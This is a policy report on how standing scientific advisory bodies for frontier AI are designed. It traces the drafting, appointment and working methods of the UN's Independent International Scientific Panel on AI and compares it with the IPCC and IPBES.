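# Designing standing scientific advisory bodies to assess frontier AI

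## What a scientific advisory body is and how its seats are filled

A scientific advisory body is a group of experts that advises decision-makers on what research shows. *Towards a Systematic Understanding of How to Institutionally Design Scientific Advisory Committees* (Hoffman, Ottersen and colleagues, 2018) covers any such group whose advice rests mainly on evidence from the natural or social sciences, whether it is called a committee, panel or board. This definition excludes research ethics boards, because their advice does not always rest on such evidence.

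These bodies are common. Groux, Hoffman and Ottersen (2018), in *A Typology of Scientific Advisory Committees*, count 47 expert advisory panels at the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2014 and 916 federal advisory committees in the United States in 2006. But Hoffman and colleagues found hardly any rigorous research on what makes a committee effective. They found mostly case studies and opinion pieces, so most claims about the right design for an AI panel rest on analogy and a handful of cases.

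A standing advisory body has a continuing mandate, like WHO's committee on essential medicines, which dates from 1977. A temporary body answers one question and dissolves. During the Zika outbreak of 2015 and 2016, for example, WHO convened a group on disinfecting aircraft that ended once it had given its advice. Groux and colleagues report a view that temporary groups suit crises and permanent ones suit long-term policy. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, fits that rule badly because the policy questions are long-term but the facts change within months.

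Two bodies come up throughout this report. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), a standing body of 40 experts. The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) is a recurring assessment now in its second edition. The UK government first commissioned it, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it.

### Assessing research, testing systems, making rules

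Both bodies produce scientific assessments, which are structured judgements of what existing research shows, written for decision-makers. The writers read the available studies, weigh them against one another and state how sure anyone can be of the conclusions.

Testing AI systems is a different job. Testers run experiments on a model, so they need access to it, computing power, and staff who know how to draw out what it can do. Government institutes do part of this work. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its ten founding members, among them Kenya, Singapore, the United States and the European Commission, as technical organisations. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*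 (2026), the network has completed guidance for outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks and keeping results comparable.

Legislatures, regulators and standards bodies make rules. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a paper with co-authors at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed separate international institutions: a commission to build scientific consensus, a joint research project on safety, and an organisation to set standards and possibly monitor compliance. They expected the commission to have little research to draw on and to face attempts to politicise it. The research project would struggle to get access to models, and the standard-setter would find it hard to keep up with the technology and to persuade states to take part.

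In practice these roles overlap. AISI tests AI systems and also supplies part of the Safety Report's secretariat. An assessment can also come close to rule-making when its writers recommend policies. Groux and colleagues treat this as a design choice with drawbacks either way, since officials may find purely descriptive advice of limited use, while a committee that prescribes too much seems to intrude on their role. Both AI bodies keep to description. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution establishing the UN Panel, calls for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes no specific policy recommendations.

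### Why ask outsiders at all?

A few companies hold most of the knowledge about frontier AI. Bengio and colleagues write that it is mostly only developers who know what data they used for training, which safety problems came up along the way, and how models did on internal evaluations. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they have released. Outsiders cannot simply rebuild a model to check, because a state-of-the-art one costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs would pass $1 billion by 2027.

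Companies are a poor sole source of advice for governments because they have a large stake in what governments conclude and commercial reasons to keep much of the evidence private. Governments also have to act before the evidence is complete. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": officials who move early may entrench measures that do not work, and officials who wait may leave society exposed. An assessment cannot remove the dilemma, but it can separate supported claims from unsupported ones and show where evidence is missing. Most states also need an outside assessment because they have neither a frontier developer nor a testing institute of their own. The UN expects its Panel to "level the information playing field" by giving every member state the same assessment at the same time.

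However well its members are chosen, a panel that synthesises existing research will miss a decisive result if companies keep it to themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of common ground among AI researchers, therefore urges policymakers to increase transparency and reporting by frontier developers. An advisory body depends on rule-makers to do this.

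### The steps of appointment

Filling a seat takes five steps, and a different party can control each one.

Candidates are found through an open call, in which anyone who meets the criteria may apply, or a nomination procedure, in which governments, academies or other listed bodies put people forward. The UN Panel used both. Individuals applied directly, and the Secretary-General had to give "due consideration" to nominations from member states. The terms of a call also affect who applies. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* required applications in English for an unpaid post, which presumably favours people whose employers will cover the cost of their time.

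Next, someone screens the candidates, removing those who are ineligible and checking for conflicts of interest, meaning financial, professional or personal ties that could bias an expert's judgement. Even when experts must disclose such ties, someone still has to decide which ones disqualify them.

Selection, the choice among those who remain, leaves the most room for discretion, and the existing bodies place it in very different hands:

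- States. Groux and colleagues describe the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a body whose members governments appoint, a description that fits its national delegations better than the scientists who draft its reports.
- An international official. WHO's Director-General may set up an expert panel in any field and convene committees from its members, as Gopinathan, Hoffman and Ottersen (2018) explain in *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*.
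- A scientific society. The Canadian government funds the Council of Canadian Academies and appoints 4 of its 12 board members, but according to Groux and colleagues the sponsor of an assessment has no part in choosing the committee that writes it.
- A chair. The Safety Report comes closest: Bengio leads the writers and bears ultimate responsibility for the text, while nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations comment on drafts.
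- The sitting members. Science academies commonly elect their own new fellows. The members of the UN Panel elect their co-chairs and vice-chairs but have no say over their successors.

Appointment is the formal act that follows, and whether it carries real power depends on the procedure. If the appointing body receives a slate, a full list that it can only accept or reject as a whole, then whoever drew up the list has in effect chosen the members, unless the body rejects it. If the body votes on each name instead, the voters make the choice.

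Members of WHO's expert committees can be re-elected after a period, while new members join. This preserves experience, but it gives members who want another term a reason to please whoever grants it. A single fixed term removes that incentive, but the committee loses experienced members when their terms end.

Experts on such bodies often serve in a personal capacity, without instructions from a government or employer, but this may not make them fully independent. The 35 senior WHO staff whom Gopinathan and colleagues interviewed thought that a fully independent committee needs autonomy from the institutions that convene or fund it, its members' employers, and those it advises. The appointment procedure mainly affects independence from the convener and does little to secure independence from members' employers.

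### Regional groups, quotas and balance

At the UN, a "region" is one of five regional groups of member states. The UN's *Groups of Member States* explains that these groups exist to spread seats in UN bodies equitably. The table gives each group's size, derived from the UN's *Regional groups of Member States*, and two councils that use the groups to allot seats.

| Regional group | States, for elections | Share of all 193 | Human Rights Council seats | Economic and Social Council seats |
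|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 54 | 28% | 13 | 14 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 28% | 13 | 11 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 12% | 6 | 6 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 17% | 8 | 10 |
| Western European and other | 29 | 15% | 7 | 13 |

Published counts of the groups' members differ slightly because of two special cases. Türkiye takes part in both the Asia-Pacific and Western groups but counts only in the Western one for elections. The United States belongs to no group, attends Western meetings as an observer, and counts as Western when seats are being filled. *Self-designated regional groups at United Nations Headquarters* therefore lists 54 or 55 members for the Asia-Pacific group and 28 or 29 for the Western group. The groups follow geography only loosely (Australia, Canada and Israel are all in the Western one), and their sizes reflect the number of states, not the number of people or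 AI researchers.

A regional seat quota reserves a fixed number of seats for each group, which need not be proportional to the group's size. The Asia Pacific Forum, a network of national human rights institutions, describes seats on the Human Rights Council and the Economic and Social Council as allocated in fixed numbers that are proportional to the groups' sizes. That description fits the Human Rights Council well, but on the Economic and Social Council the Western group has 24% of the seats with 15% of the states.

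A duty of geographical balance requires the selector to spread seats across regions but sets no number for each. The UN Panel's seats are filled this way, with at most two members of any one nationality or affiliation. A proportional quota would divide 40 seats into 11 African, 11 Asia-Pacific, 5 Eastern European, 7 Latin American and Caribbean, and 6 Western. The selector may depart from those figures under a duty of balance, and nobody can prove a breach of it just by counting seats.

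Whether a quota or balance seems preferable depends a good deal on how much one trusts the selector. A quota protects a region from being passed over, but a weaker candidate from one group may take a seat from a stronger one in another. Balance lets the selector weigh region against expertise for each seat, but the selector may do this badly or for political reasons. Neither method settles which region a Nigerian scientist counts toward if she has spent her career in California.

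### Credibility, salience, legitimacy

The usual standard for judging advisory bodies comes from environmental policy. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues studied water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries, and concluded that information must be salient, credible and legitimate to influence decisions. They repeated the argument for a wider readership in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*.

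Information has credibility when its audience believes that it meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. It has salience when it is relevant to a decision the audience faces and arrives before that decision is made. It has legitimacy when the audience believes that the process was fair, meaning that the work was unbiased and the people who did it considered the audience's values and concerns.

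On this account, each quality must reach a minimum level, and more of one does not make up for too little of another. For example, governments largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it addressed questions they had little interest in. The three qualities also trade off against each other. Involving officials early makes experts more likely to answer the right questions, but it also makes outsiders more likely to suspect that politics influenced the answers.

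Different audiences judge these qualities differently, so a report can be credible to one government and suspect to another. Cash and colleagues add that people who cannot check the science judge its credibility by proxies, such as who took part. They also judge legitimacy partly by who took part and who did not. This is why membership lists attract so much argument. A famous name may add credibility with one audience, while the absence of anyone from an entire region reduces legitimacy with another.

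Gopinathan and colleagues made one change to the scheme, replacing "credibility" with "quality", because they thought some standards of good advice, such as peer review and proper use of evidence, apply whatever an audience thinks. The distinction seems worth keeping for AI, since people could easily distrust a panel that is right or trust one that is wrong.

### Capture

In the study of regulation, capture occurs when a regulator advances the interests of the industry it oversees, or of another special interest, at the public's expense. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) uses this definition and extends the concern to scientific experts who advise regulators. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, cited in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), defines capture more broadly as the process through which special interests affect any form of state intervention. Because an advisory body does not regulate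 anyone, capture here means a lasting bias in its work towards the interests of those it assesses, or of a state, rather than a single lost argument over a paragraph.

*Law Proofing the Future* names three conditions that raise the risk: rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its overseers, and concentrated resources. Frontier AI meets all of them. The tilt could come about by several routes:

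- A company or government gets sympathetic people onto the panel, or keeps critics off it.
- A donor pays for staff or travel, and members grow reluctant to offend the donor.
- The panel relies on developers for facts and sees only what they choose to disclose.
- Academics who need a company's computing power, data or future jobs drift towards questions that suit the company, a pattern that *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) labels "industry capture".
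- An interested party defines the problem, which steers attention before anyone has looked at evidence; *Brainrot* (2026) takes from the political scientist Deborah Stone the point that defining a problem is itself a political act.
- Experts come to share an industry's outlook without anyone having paid or pressed them.
- A state with a say over the wording softens a finding that it dislikes.

### Where the views part

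Almost no one in this debate objects to independent advice, but people disagree about who should choose the experts and who should approve the final text of their reports. Some would give states a say in both, because they think governments use advice they helped produce. Others would leave both to scientists, because they worry that if diplomats can edit a report, it may include only statements no one objects to. A third group focuses on which authority the advisers should serve, and would attach them to a national or regional body that can act on their findings.

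Part of this is a dispute about what fairness between states requires, which evidence will not settle. The rest depends on facts: whether regional balance reduces a panel's expertise, whether people who hold seats for years and publish once a year can keep pace with AI, whether and how developers can capture such a panel, and whether governments use what it tells them.

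## How the UN's AI panel was designed and appointed

Between March and August 2025, negotiators in New York went through five drafts and a final text, and the power to choose the UN Panel's experts moved from one party to another between versions. The drafts show which arrangements governments considered and rejected, but they are weaker evidence of why, since diplomats seldom publish their reasons.

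### From a temporary group to a standing one

The proposal came from the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group that UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023 to study international cooperation on governing AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue. According to the United Nations, the advisory body gave policy advice to the Secretary-General, while the Panel assesses science for all member states. An official can choose his own advisers without much complaint, but the Panel's assessments would go to 193 governments, and many of them wanted a say in choosing its experts.

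Member states took up both proposals in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that they adopted in September 2024. The Compact committed them to setting up an independent, multidisciplinary panel to assess AI's impacts, risks and opportunities. It left the details to later talks, which Costa Rica and Spain co-facilitated.

The co-facilitators consulted member states and outside groups in January and February 2025 and collected the results in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). It proposed that a selection committee would oversee an open nomination process and look for scientific merit, geographical balance, and diversity of gender, culture and language. The paper left open who would sit on the committee. The table shows how the proposals changed after that.

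| Text | Who selects the experts | Who appoints them | Balance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March 2025 | Secretary-General (20 experts); General Assembly (40 advisers) | The same two parties | Geographical balance for experts; advisers' seats split equally among regional groups |
| Rev1, 15 May | A committee of 20, half of them state nominees and half the Secretary-General's appointees | The same committee | Panel officers from the five regional groups |
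| Rev2, 4 June | Secretary-General, through a "closed list" of 40 | General Assembly | Geographical balance |
| Rev3, 24 June | Secretary-General, through a list of 40 | General Assembly | Geographical balance; at most two members per nationality |
| Rev4, 17 July | Secretary-General, through a list of 40 | General Assembly | Geographical balance; at most two members per affiliation |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | Secretary-General, through a list of 40 | General Assembly | Geographical balance; at most two members per nationality or affiliation |

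### Two committees with unequal powers

The zero draft would have put 60 people on two committees, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), a summary by CADE, a civil-society alliance that followed the talks. The Secretary-General would have appointed an Expert Committee of 20 to define the research areas, set up working groups, supply their chairs and oversee everything the Panel published. The General Assembly would have elected an Advisory Committee of 40 to contribute to work that the experts led.

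The draft set a regional quota only for the advisers. It divided their 40 seats equally among the regional groups, eight each, according to the text that the International Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, published with its own comments in ICC (2025). The equal split was far from proportional to the number of states in each group, since the Eastern European group would have had one seat for about every three states and the African group one for about every seven. In choosing the 20 experts, the Secretary-General had only to give due consideration to geographical and gender balance, expertise and a spread of disciplines.

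This arrangement guaranteed every region seats and gave states a real election, while a small appointed group stayed in charge of the science. ICC liked the size of the Expert Committee because 20 people could move quickly, and it wanted the committee to include company scientists. The drawback of this two-tier panel was that the regions' guaranteed seats were on the committee with less power. The design looks like an attempt to satisfy both the governments that wanted elections and those that wanted a scientific body, though that is an inference from the text.

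The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) built on the zero draft and proposed a larger role for the weaker committee. As an Advisory Council, it would approve the final report and could amend the wording, with a two-thirds majority required for each amendment. The proposal also provided for notes of dissenting opinions. Neither idea appears in rev2 or any later text.

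### A committee to choose the panel

Rev1 replaced the two committees with a single panel of 40, whose members a new Independent Appointment Committee would choose. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), member states would nominate ten of the committee's members and the Secretary-General would appoint the other ten. A second new body, the Plenary on AI, would elect the ten state nominees. The Plenary, a subsidiary of the General Assembly, would meet twice a year, hear reports from the Panel and give the Panel input.

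The committee would have put some distance between the experts and everyone with an interest in choosing them. The states' nominees and the Secretary-General's appointees would each have held ten seats, so neither group could have outvoted the other. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital, counts the committee among rev1's "important improvements". But the committee would have been slow and complicated to set up, because states would have had to create the Plenary, nominate candidates for the committee and elect them before anyone could start choosing scientists. An evenly divided committee could also have deadlocked.

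According to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), Rev1 also called for the Panel to have two co-chairs and three vice-chairs from the five regional groups, presumably one from each.

### A list from the Secretary-General

Less than three weeks later, rev2 removed both new bodies. The Secretary-General would instead launch an open call and recommend a "closed list" of 40 names, and the General Assembly would appoint them. Rev2 also dropped the link between officers and regional groups, which left the five groups with no formal role in the Panel's design. The officers would now be one co-chair from a developed country, one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs chosen with consideration for geographical and gender balance.

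Global Partners Digital called rev2 a "clear regression" and its appointment process more "state-centric". "State-centric" fits the formal act of appointment, which had moved from the committee to an assembly of states, but it fits the selection of members less well. Under rev1, states would have nominated half the people who chose the members, whereas under rev2 they could put names forward and then accept or reject a finished slate. Most of the power had moved to the Secretary-General. The new process was quicker and made one official answerable for the result, but nobody independent would check that official's choices.

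Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the talks, recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that his bloc wanted governments to have a loose link to the Panel for administrative and governance guidance, and a greater role in nominating experts. He says countries of the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel through which governments might influence the Panel. Rev1's Plenary would have been such a channel, so northern opposition may explain why the Plenary disappeared, although Oweke does not say so. Northern negotiators might describe their position differently.

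By mid-June, the Group of 77 and China, the bloc of developing countries that Oweke had represented, had said it could not support the draft. Global Partners Digital reports that the bloc's objections went beyond the appointment process, and that it wanted member states to have primacy in AI governance and more support for developing countries writing their own AI laws and policies.

Rev2 was also the weakest draft on conflicts of interest. The zero draft required all candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, but in rev2 the Assembly only "encourages" them to do so. The full text of rev2 is in the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*.

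### Caps, disclosure and nominations

Rev3 made disclosure compulsory again. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) lists the other main additions, including a limit of two members per nationality, a ban on UN employees, and up to two updates a year to the General Assembly instead of rev2's one. Rev3 also added the phrase "with balanced geographic representation" to the sentence that creates the Panel. The extra updates gave governments a little more contact with the Panel but no power over it. They may have been a concession to the developing countries, but no published account confirms this.

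Oweke gives a more likely reason for the ban on UN employees, writing that governments wanted to insulate the Panel from the UN itself because its agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donor money and sometimes lobby governments to favour their own.

Rev4 replaced the limit of two members per nationality with a limit of two per affiliation. Rev3 would have allowed a multinational company to supply six members from three countries, while rev4 would have allowed a country with many universities and laboratories to fill a large part of the Panel, provided that no employer had more than two seats. The final resolution prevented both outcomes by allowing no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. The drawback is that the Secretary-General must pass over the third-best candidate from a country even if that person is stronger than anyone else available, and a few countries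 have a large share of the people who work on frontier AI.

The rule on nominations also changed. Rev2 and rev3 required the Secretary-General to give due consideration to nominations from member states "and other nominations". Rev4, in the version published by the United Nations, replaced that duty with an instruction to take into account candidates from countries at varying levels of technological development. The final text kept that instruction and restored the duty to consider nominations from member states, but omitted "and other nominations". A science academy or civil-society group could still encourage someone to apply, but only a government's nominee has a formal claim to consideration.

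By the summer, much of the argument had shifted from the Panel to what governments should produce from the Global Dialogue, the annual UN meeting at which the Panel presents its report. In rev3 the outcome was to be a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, and in rev4 a negotiated declaration. The final text provides for consultations to reach "common understandings", and CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) treats this as the most significant late change. The General Assembly adopted the final text as a resolution on 26 August 2025 without a vote.

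### What the resolution settles and what it leaves open

Resolution 79/325 requires geographical balance and allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, but it sets no quota of seats for each region. The zero draft split seats equally among regions only for a committee of advisers, which no longer exists.

The resolution gives governments no power over the text of the Panel's reports. Their formal channel is two meetings a year at which the General Assembly may "hear views" with the co-chairs. According to the United Nations, UN officials do not review or approve the findings either. Governments' one source of leverage is the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when they may decide whether the Panel's terms of reference continue. The members will then be little more than halfway through their terms, so they will have published at most a couple of reports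 before governments can rewrite or end their mandate.

The zero draft would have let members serve a second term. It also gave the first Expert Committee a shorter term than the Advisory Committee, so that the two would not change members at the same time. The UN General Assembly kept neither provision. The final resolution sets a three-year term but doesn't say whether members may serve again, how to fill a vacancy or how to remove someone. All 40 terms end on the same day, so unless the Assembly reappoints some members in 2029, the Panel will have no members with experience on it.

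The largest gap is procedural. The Panel was given no rules on how many members must agree to a finding, who may draft, how to choose evidence or who should review a report before publication. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of all member states decides such rules. Oweke attributes the lack of rules to political expediency, since governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution instead. He concludes that the Panel's officers must write the rules as well as apply them. In remarks published by the United Nations, Guterres instead gave the task to the whole Panel, telling its first meeting that it would establish its own working methods within a few months.

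This silence has an advantage for a body meant to be independent of governments, because governments that write a panel's rules can also use them to slow it down. But outsiders then depend on the Panel to tell them what its rules are.

### From 2,600 applications to 40 names

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, about 65 per seat. Three UN offices screened them. One was the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, according to Citizen Portal's *UN announces independent international scientific panel on AI approved by General Assembly* (2026). This AI-written summary of the UN's announcement calls the review independent.

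The selection process may have been independent of governments, but it was not independent of the UN. Member states had tried to confine UN bodies to administrative support, but the resolution left the Secretary-General free to organise the screening as he liked. Over 98% of applicants were eliminated between the open call and the final list, at stages that UN officials controlled.

According to the United Nations, officials first assessed candidates on merit, then also considered discipline, region, gender, level of development and member states' nominations when choosing among them. If officials set a high bar for expertise and applied the balance rules only to people who cleared it, balancing the panel would have sacrificed little expertise. If the bar was low, the later criteria strongly influenced who was chosen. The UN's account contains no shortlist, scores or weights that would show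 how high the bar was.

Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) shows that it had two members each from Germany and the United States, the most allowed from any one country. The final Panel has 19 women and 21 men, from all five UN regions.

### One vote on forty people

The General Assembly voted on the list eight days later, on 12 February. It had adopted the resolution without a vote and might well have approved the list the same way, but the United States, which objected to the Panel as an overreach of the UN's mandate, asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list, appointing all 40 people on it, by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), records that Paraguay joined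 the United States in voting against and that Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. There was little open opposition, but the endorsement was not universal, since 72 of the UN's 193 members did not take part in the vote.

Ukraine abstained in the vote on the Panel's members. Its representative supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, citing links to Russian state institutions that included managing a state-owned bank. The Assembly held a single vote on the whole list, so Ukraine could not vote against one person without also voting against the other 39. Negotiators had removed the word "closed" from the description of the list in rev3, and nothing in the final text prevents the Assembly from voting name by name, but it still treated the list as closed. Mexico praised the care that had gone into the selection and said it regretted that anyone had requested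 a vote "on the list as a whole".

A vote on each name would have let governments block experts with disqualifying conflicts of interest, but also experts whose findings they disliked. Removing people would also have upset the list's balance of region, gender and discipline. The Assembly's method protected that balance but involved no real scrutiny of individuals, which makes the Secretary-General's earlier checks more important.

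The members' terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.

### Officers and secretariat

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs. The rules require one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Ressa is a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Bengio also chairs the Safety Report, and Ressa told the General Assembly in June that the Panel had drawn on that report's synthesis of AI's impacts and risks. The overlap saves work but makes the two assessments less independent of each other than their separate origins suggest. The resolution also allows up to three vice-chairs, but none appear in the UN's account of the election.

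The zero draft assigned the secretariat's work to three bodies: the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the ITU and UNESCO (the UN's agency for education, science and culture). Rev2 removed their names. Oweke writes that member states did not want to entrust the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and wanted to draw on a wider group of UN bodies that work on AI. The final resolution therefore refers to "system-wide capacities" and a working group of UN agencies.

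Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy for technology, and his Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinate the secretariat, which includes staff from the ITU and UNESCO and can also call on other parts of the UN. Governments had removed this arrangement of three bodies from the text, but the vague wording that let them agree also let the Secretary-General return to it.

How much this matters depends on what the secretariat does. Oweke recalls that governments meant the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help. The UN describes a somewhat wider role, including "other substantive support as requested by the Panel", but insists that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. Substantive support could mean anything from finding papers to writing first drafts. The panel's forty experts are unpaid and have other jobs, so they would have good reason to ask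 for a lot of it.

### How the Panel works and handles disagreement

When the General Assembly appointed the members, the United Kingdom urged them to agree on procedures for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion, and to make those procedures public. The Panel does not appear to have published operating procedures. The fullest account of its methods is the co-chairs' briefing to the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, which is available in an automatically generated transcript that may contain errors (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026).

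The members began by choosing seven themes and forming a working group for each:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in fields such as health, education and agriculture
- the economy and jobs
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- the management of AI, including reliability and countries' capacity to handle it

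Members ranked the groups and joined those that suited their expertise. A volunteer in each group kept it on schedule and reported to a weekly meeting of the whole Panel, but had no extra say over the content. Every member could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings.

An additional group grew out of an April meeting in Madrid, held after Spain offered to host the Panel. It has at least one volunteer from each working group and makes urgent editorial decisions between meetings of the full Panel. This group probably has more influence over the final wording than any other, since late edits often determine how strong a claim sounds. Its meetings are open to all members, which limits the risk that a few people take over the text, but some members may not have time to attend. Bengio said most members already had two or three meetings a week.

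The Panel seeks consensus but does not require it. In Madrid, members worried that one person might hold up the whole report over a single statement, so they agreed that each member would review the complete text at the end and decide whether to sign off. Anyone who refused could have their disagreement stated at the end of the report but could not stop publication. Bengio told the Assembly that nobody had used this option for the first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published on 1 July.

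This rule seems sensible because it avoids the veto that a unanimity requirement would give each member, and it gives dissenters a place to be heard. But Bengio spoke of including points on which a "sufficient majority" agreed, without saying how large that is. The absence of dissent is also hard to interpret. It could mean that 40 experts agreed on the evidence, or that they softened the wording until nobody objected. Ressa's remarks suggest some of each. She said that members had reached consensus on most issues with surprising ease across national lines, but also that consensus "has a cost", and she described the report as the floor of the members' concern, not its ceiling. Readers who see only the agreed text cannot tell how much more concerned some members are.

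Several delegations pressed for more detail at the same meeting. The European Union asked how the Panel manages conflicts of interest and how its report would reflect scientific disagreements. The United Kingdom returned to its February request, asking whether the Panel would publish its methodology and how members had shared the drafting with people outside it. The co-chairs described the sign-off procedure and listed their safeguards, including continuing disclosure of interests, confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who may see documents or attend meetings. They did not directly answer whether the methodology would be published or who else had drafted the text. The chair of the meeting had invited written questions, so a fuller reply may exist.

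A week after the preliminary report's release, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the report left unresolved how the Panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. The confidentiality rules that keep governments and companies out of the Panel's discussions make its independence harder to demonstrate, because they also exclude anyone who might confirm that governments and companies were absent. Written procedures would help, since the Panel could publish them without revealing what members said. Bengio told the Assembly that the Panel would keep refining its processes before its first full annual report in 2027 and might set up a way to consult outside experts.

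## The case for giving states a say in members and text

Under resolution 79/325, governments vote on the UN Panel's members but have no say over its findings. Supporters of a larger role for states argue mainly that governments accept findings more readily from a body they helped to form, and that countries that build no frontier AI need a way to raise their own questions.

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) argue in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* that states are more likely to accept a panel's work if they are involved in it. They expect "mechanisms of indirect political influence" to make a panel more likely to produce work that countries see as politically relevant. They also expect a report with member states' support to get more publicity and have more effect on policy, presumably in part because a delegation cannot easily dismiss a sentence it has already agreed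 to.

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that a leading AI research conference should organise scientific consensus. Even so, Bommasani attributes the credibility of the IPCC's process partly to governments' deep involvement in selecting experts and deciding what the reports cover.

The United States registered a "strong objection" to the UN Panel even though it could nominate candidates and vote on the list, which included two Americans. A say in membership is unlikely to win over a government that thinks the UN should not be working on the subject at all.

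The argument about whose questions get asked has come mainly from developing countries. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China and recalled the bloc's call for frameworks that "guarantee the fair inclusion of developing countries" in shaping AI governance. According to UNRIC, China urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries across regions and stages of development. Iran's representative said the "voice of developing countries must be heard". Spain, speaking also for Costa Rica, the resolution's other co-facilitator, said AI needs governance frameworks "that no State can build by itself".

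The worry behind these statements is that the report will leave out questions that nobody on the Panel thinks to ask. Experts from countries with large AI companies might concentrate on what the next generation of models will be able to do. A government with no AI company may care more about how well existing models work in its languages, or what automation will do to its call centres.

In UNRIC's account, however, none of these speakers asked for control over the Panel's wording. A state can get its questions asked by nominating members or helping to choose topics, without editing the Panel's answers. Only the argument about acceptance gives states a reason to want control over the text.

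According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–20 June 2025* (2025), developing countries in talks on a new scientific panel for chemicals and waste asked for equal representation with developed countries, including on the expert committee, and for decisions by consensus. Consensus in a plenary of governments gives every state something close to a veto.

### How other bodies fill their seats

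Governments already help to choose the experts on four comparable bodies. The table sets their rules beside the UN Panel's.

| Body | Seats | Regional rule | Who nominates | Who appoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biodiversity platform's Multidisciplinary Expert Panel | 25 | Five from each of the five UN regions | States propose candidates; each region nominates five | Plenary of member states, normally by consensus |
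| IPCC Bureau | 34 | The Chair represents no region; six regions share the other 33 seats (7, 6, 4, 4, 4 and 8) | Governments | All member governments, by secret ballot |
| Chemical weapons treaty's Scientific Advisory Board | 25 | "Fair distribution" across regions, without numbers | States | Director-General, after consulting states |
| Chemicals and waste panel's Interdisciplinary Expert Committee | Undecided as of December 2025 | Equal numbers from each of the five UN regions | Governments | Plenary of member states |
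| UN Panel on AI | 40 | Geographical balance; at most two members per nationality or affiliation | Anyone may apply; states' nominees get "due consideration" | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |

#### The biodiversity platform

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) gives states the most complete control of appointments. According to a note to its member states (IPBES, 2025), states propose candidates, and the secretariat publishes the candidates' CVs and the names of the proposing states. Each region then agrees on five nominees, and the Plenary, where all member states sit, elects the panel by consensus unless it decides to vote. If a region cannot agree, the Plenary decides for it.

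Under IPBES rules, members serve for their personal expertise and do not represent their regions. But even if each of the five regions chooses five well-qualified members, the panel may have too many forest ecologists and no ocean experts. IPBES therefore suggests that regions bring shortlists of five to ten names to the session and consult one another before each chooses five.

The panel's main power is to select the experts who write IPBES assessments, oversee their work and review their drafts several times. Members serve three-year terms and can be re-elected once. In 2025, 15 of the 25 members had reached that limit and 10 could stay for another term, so some experience was likely to carry over. That continuity comes from re-election, which the UN Panel's resolution does not mention.

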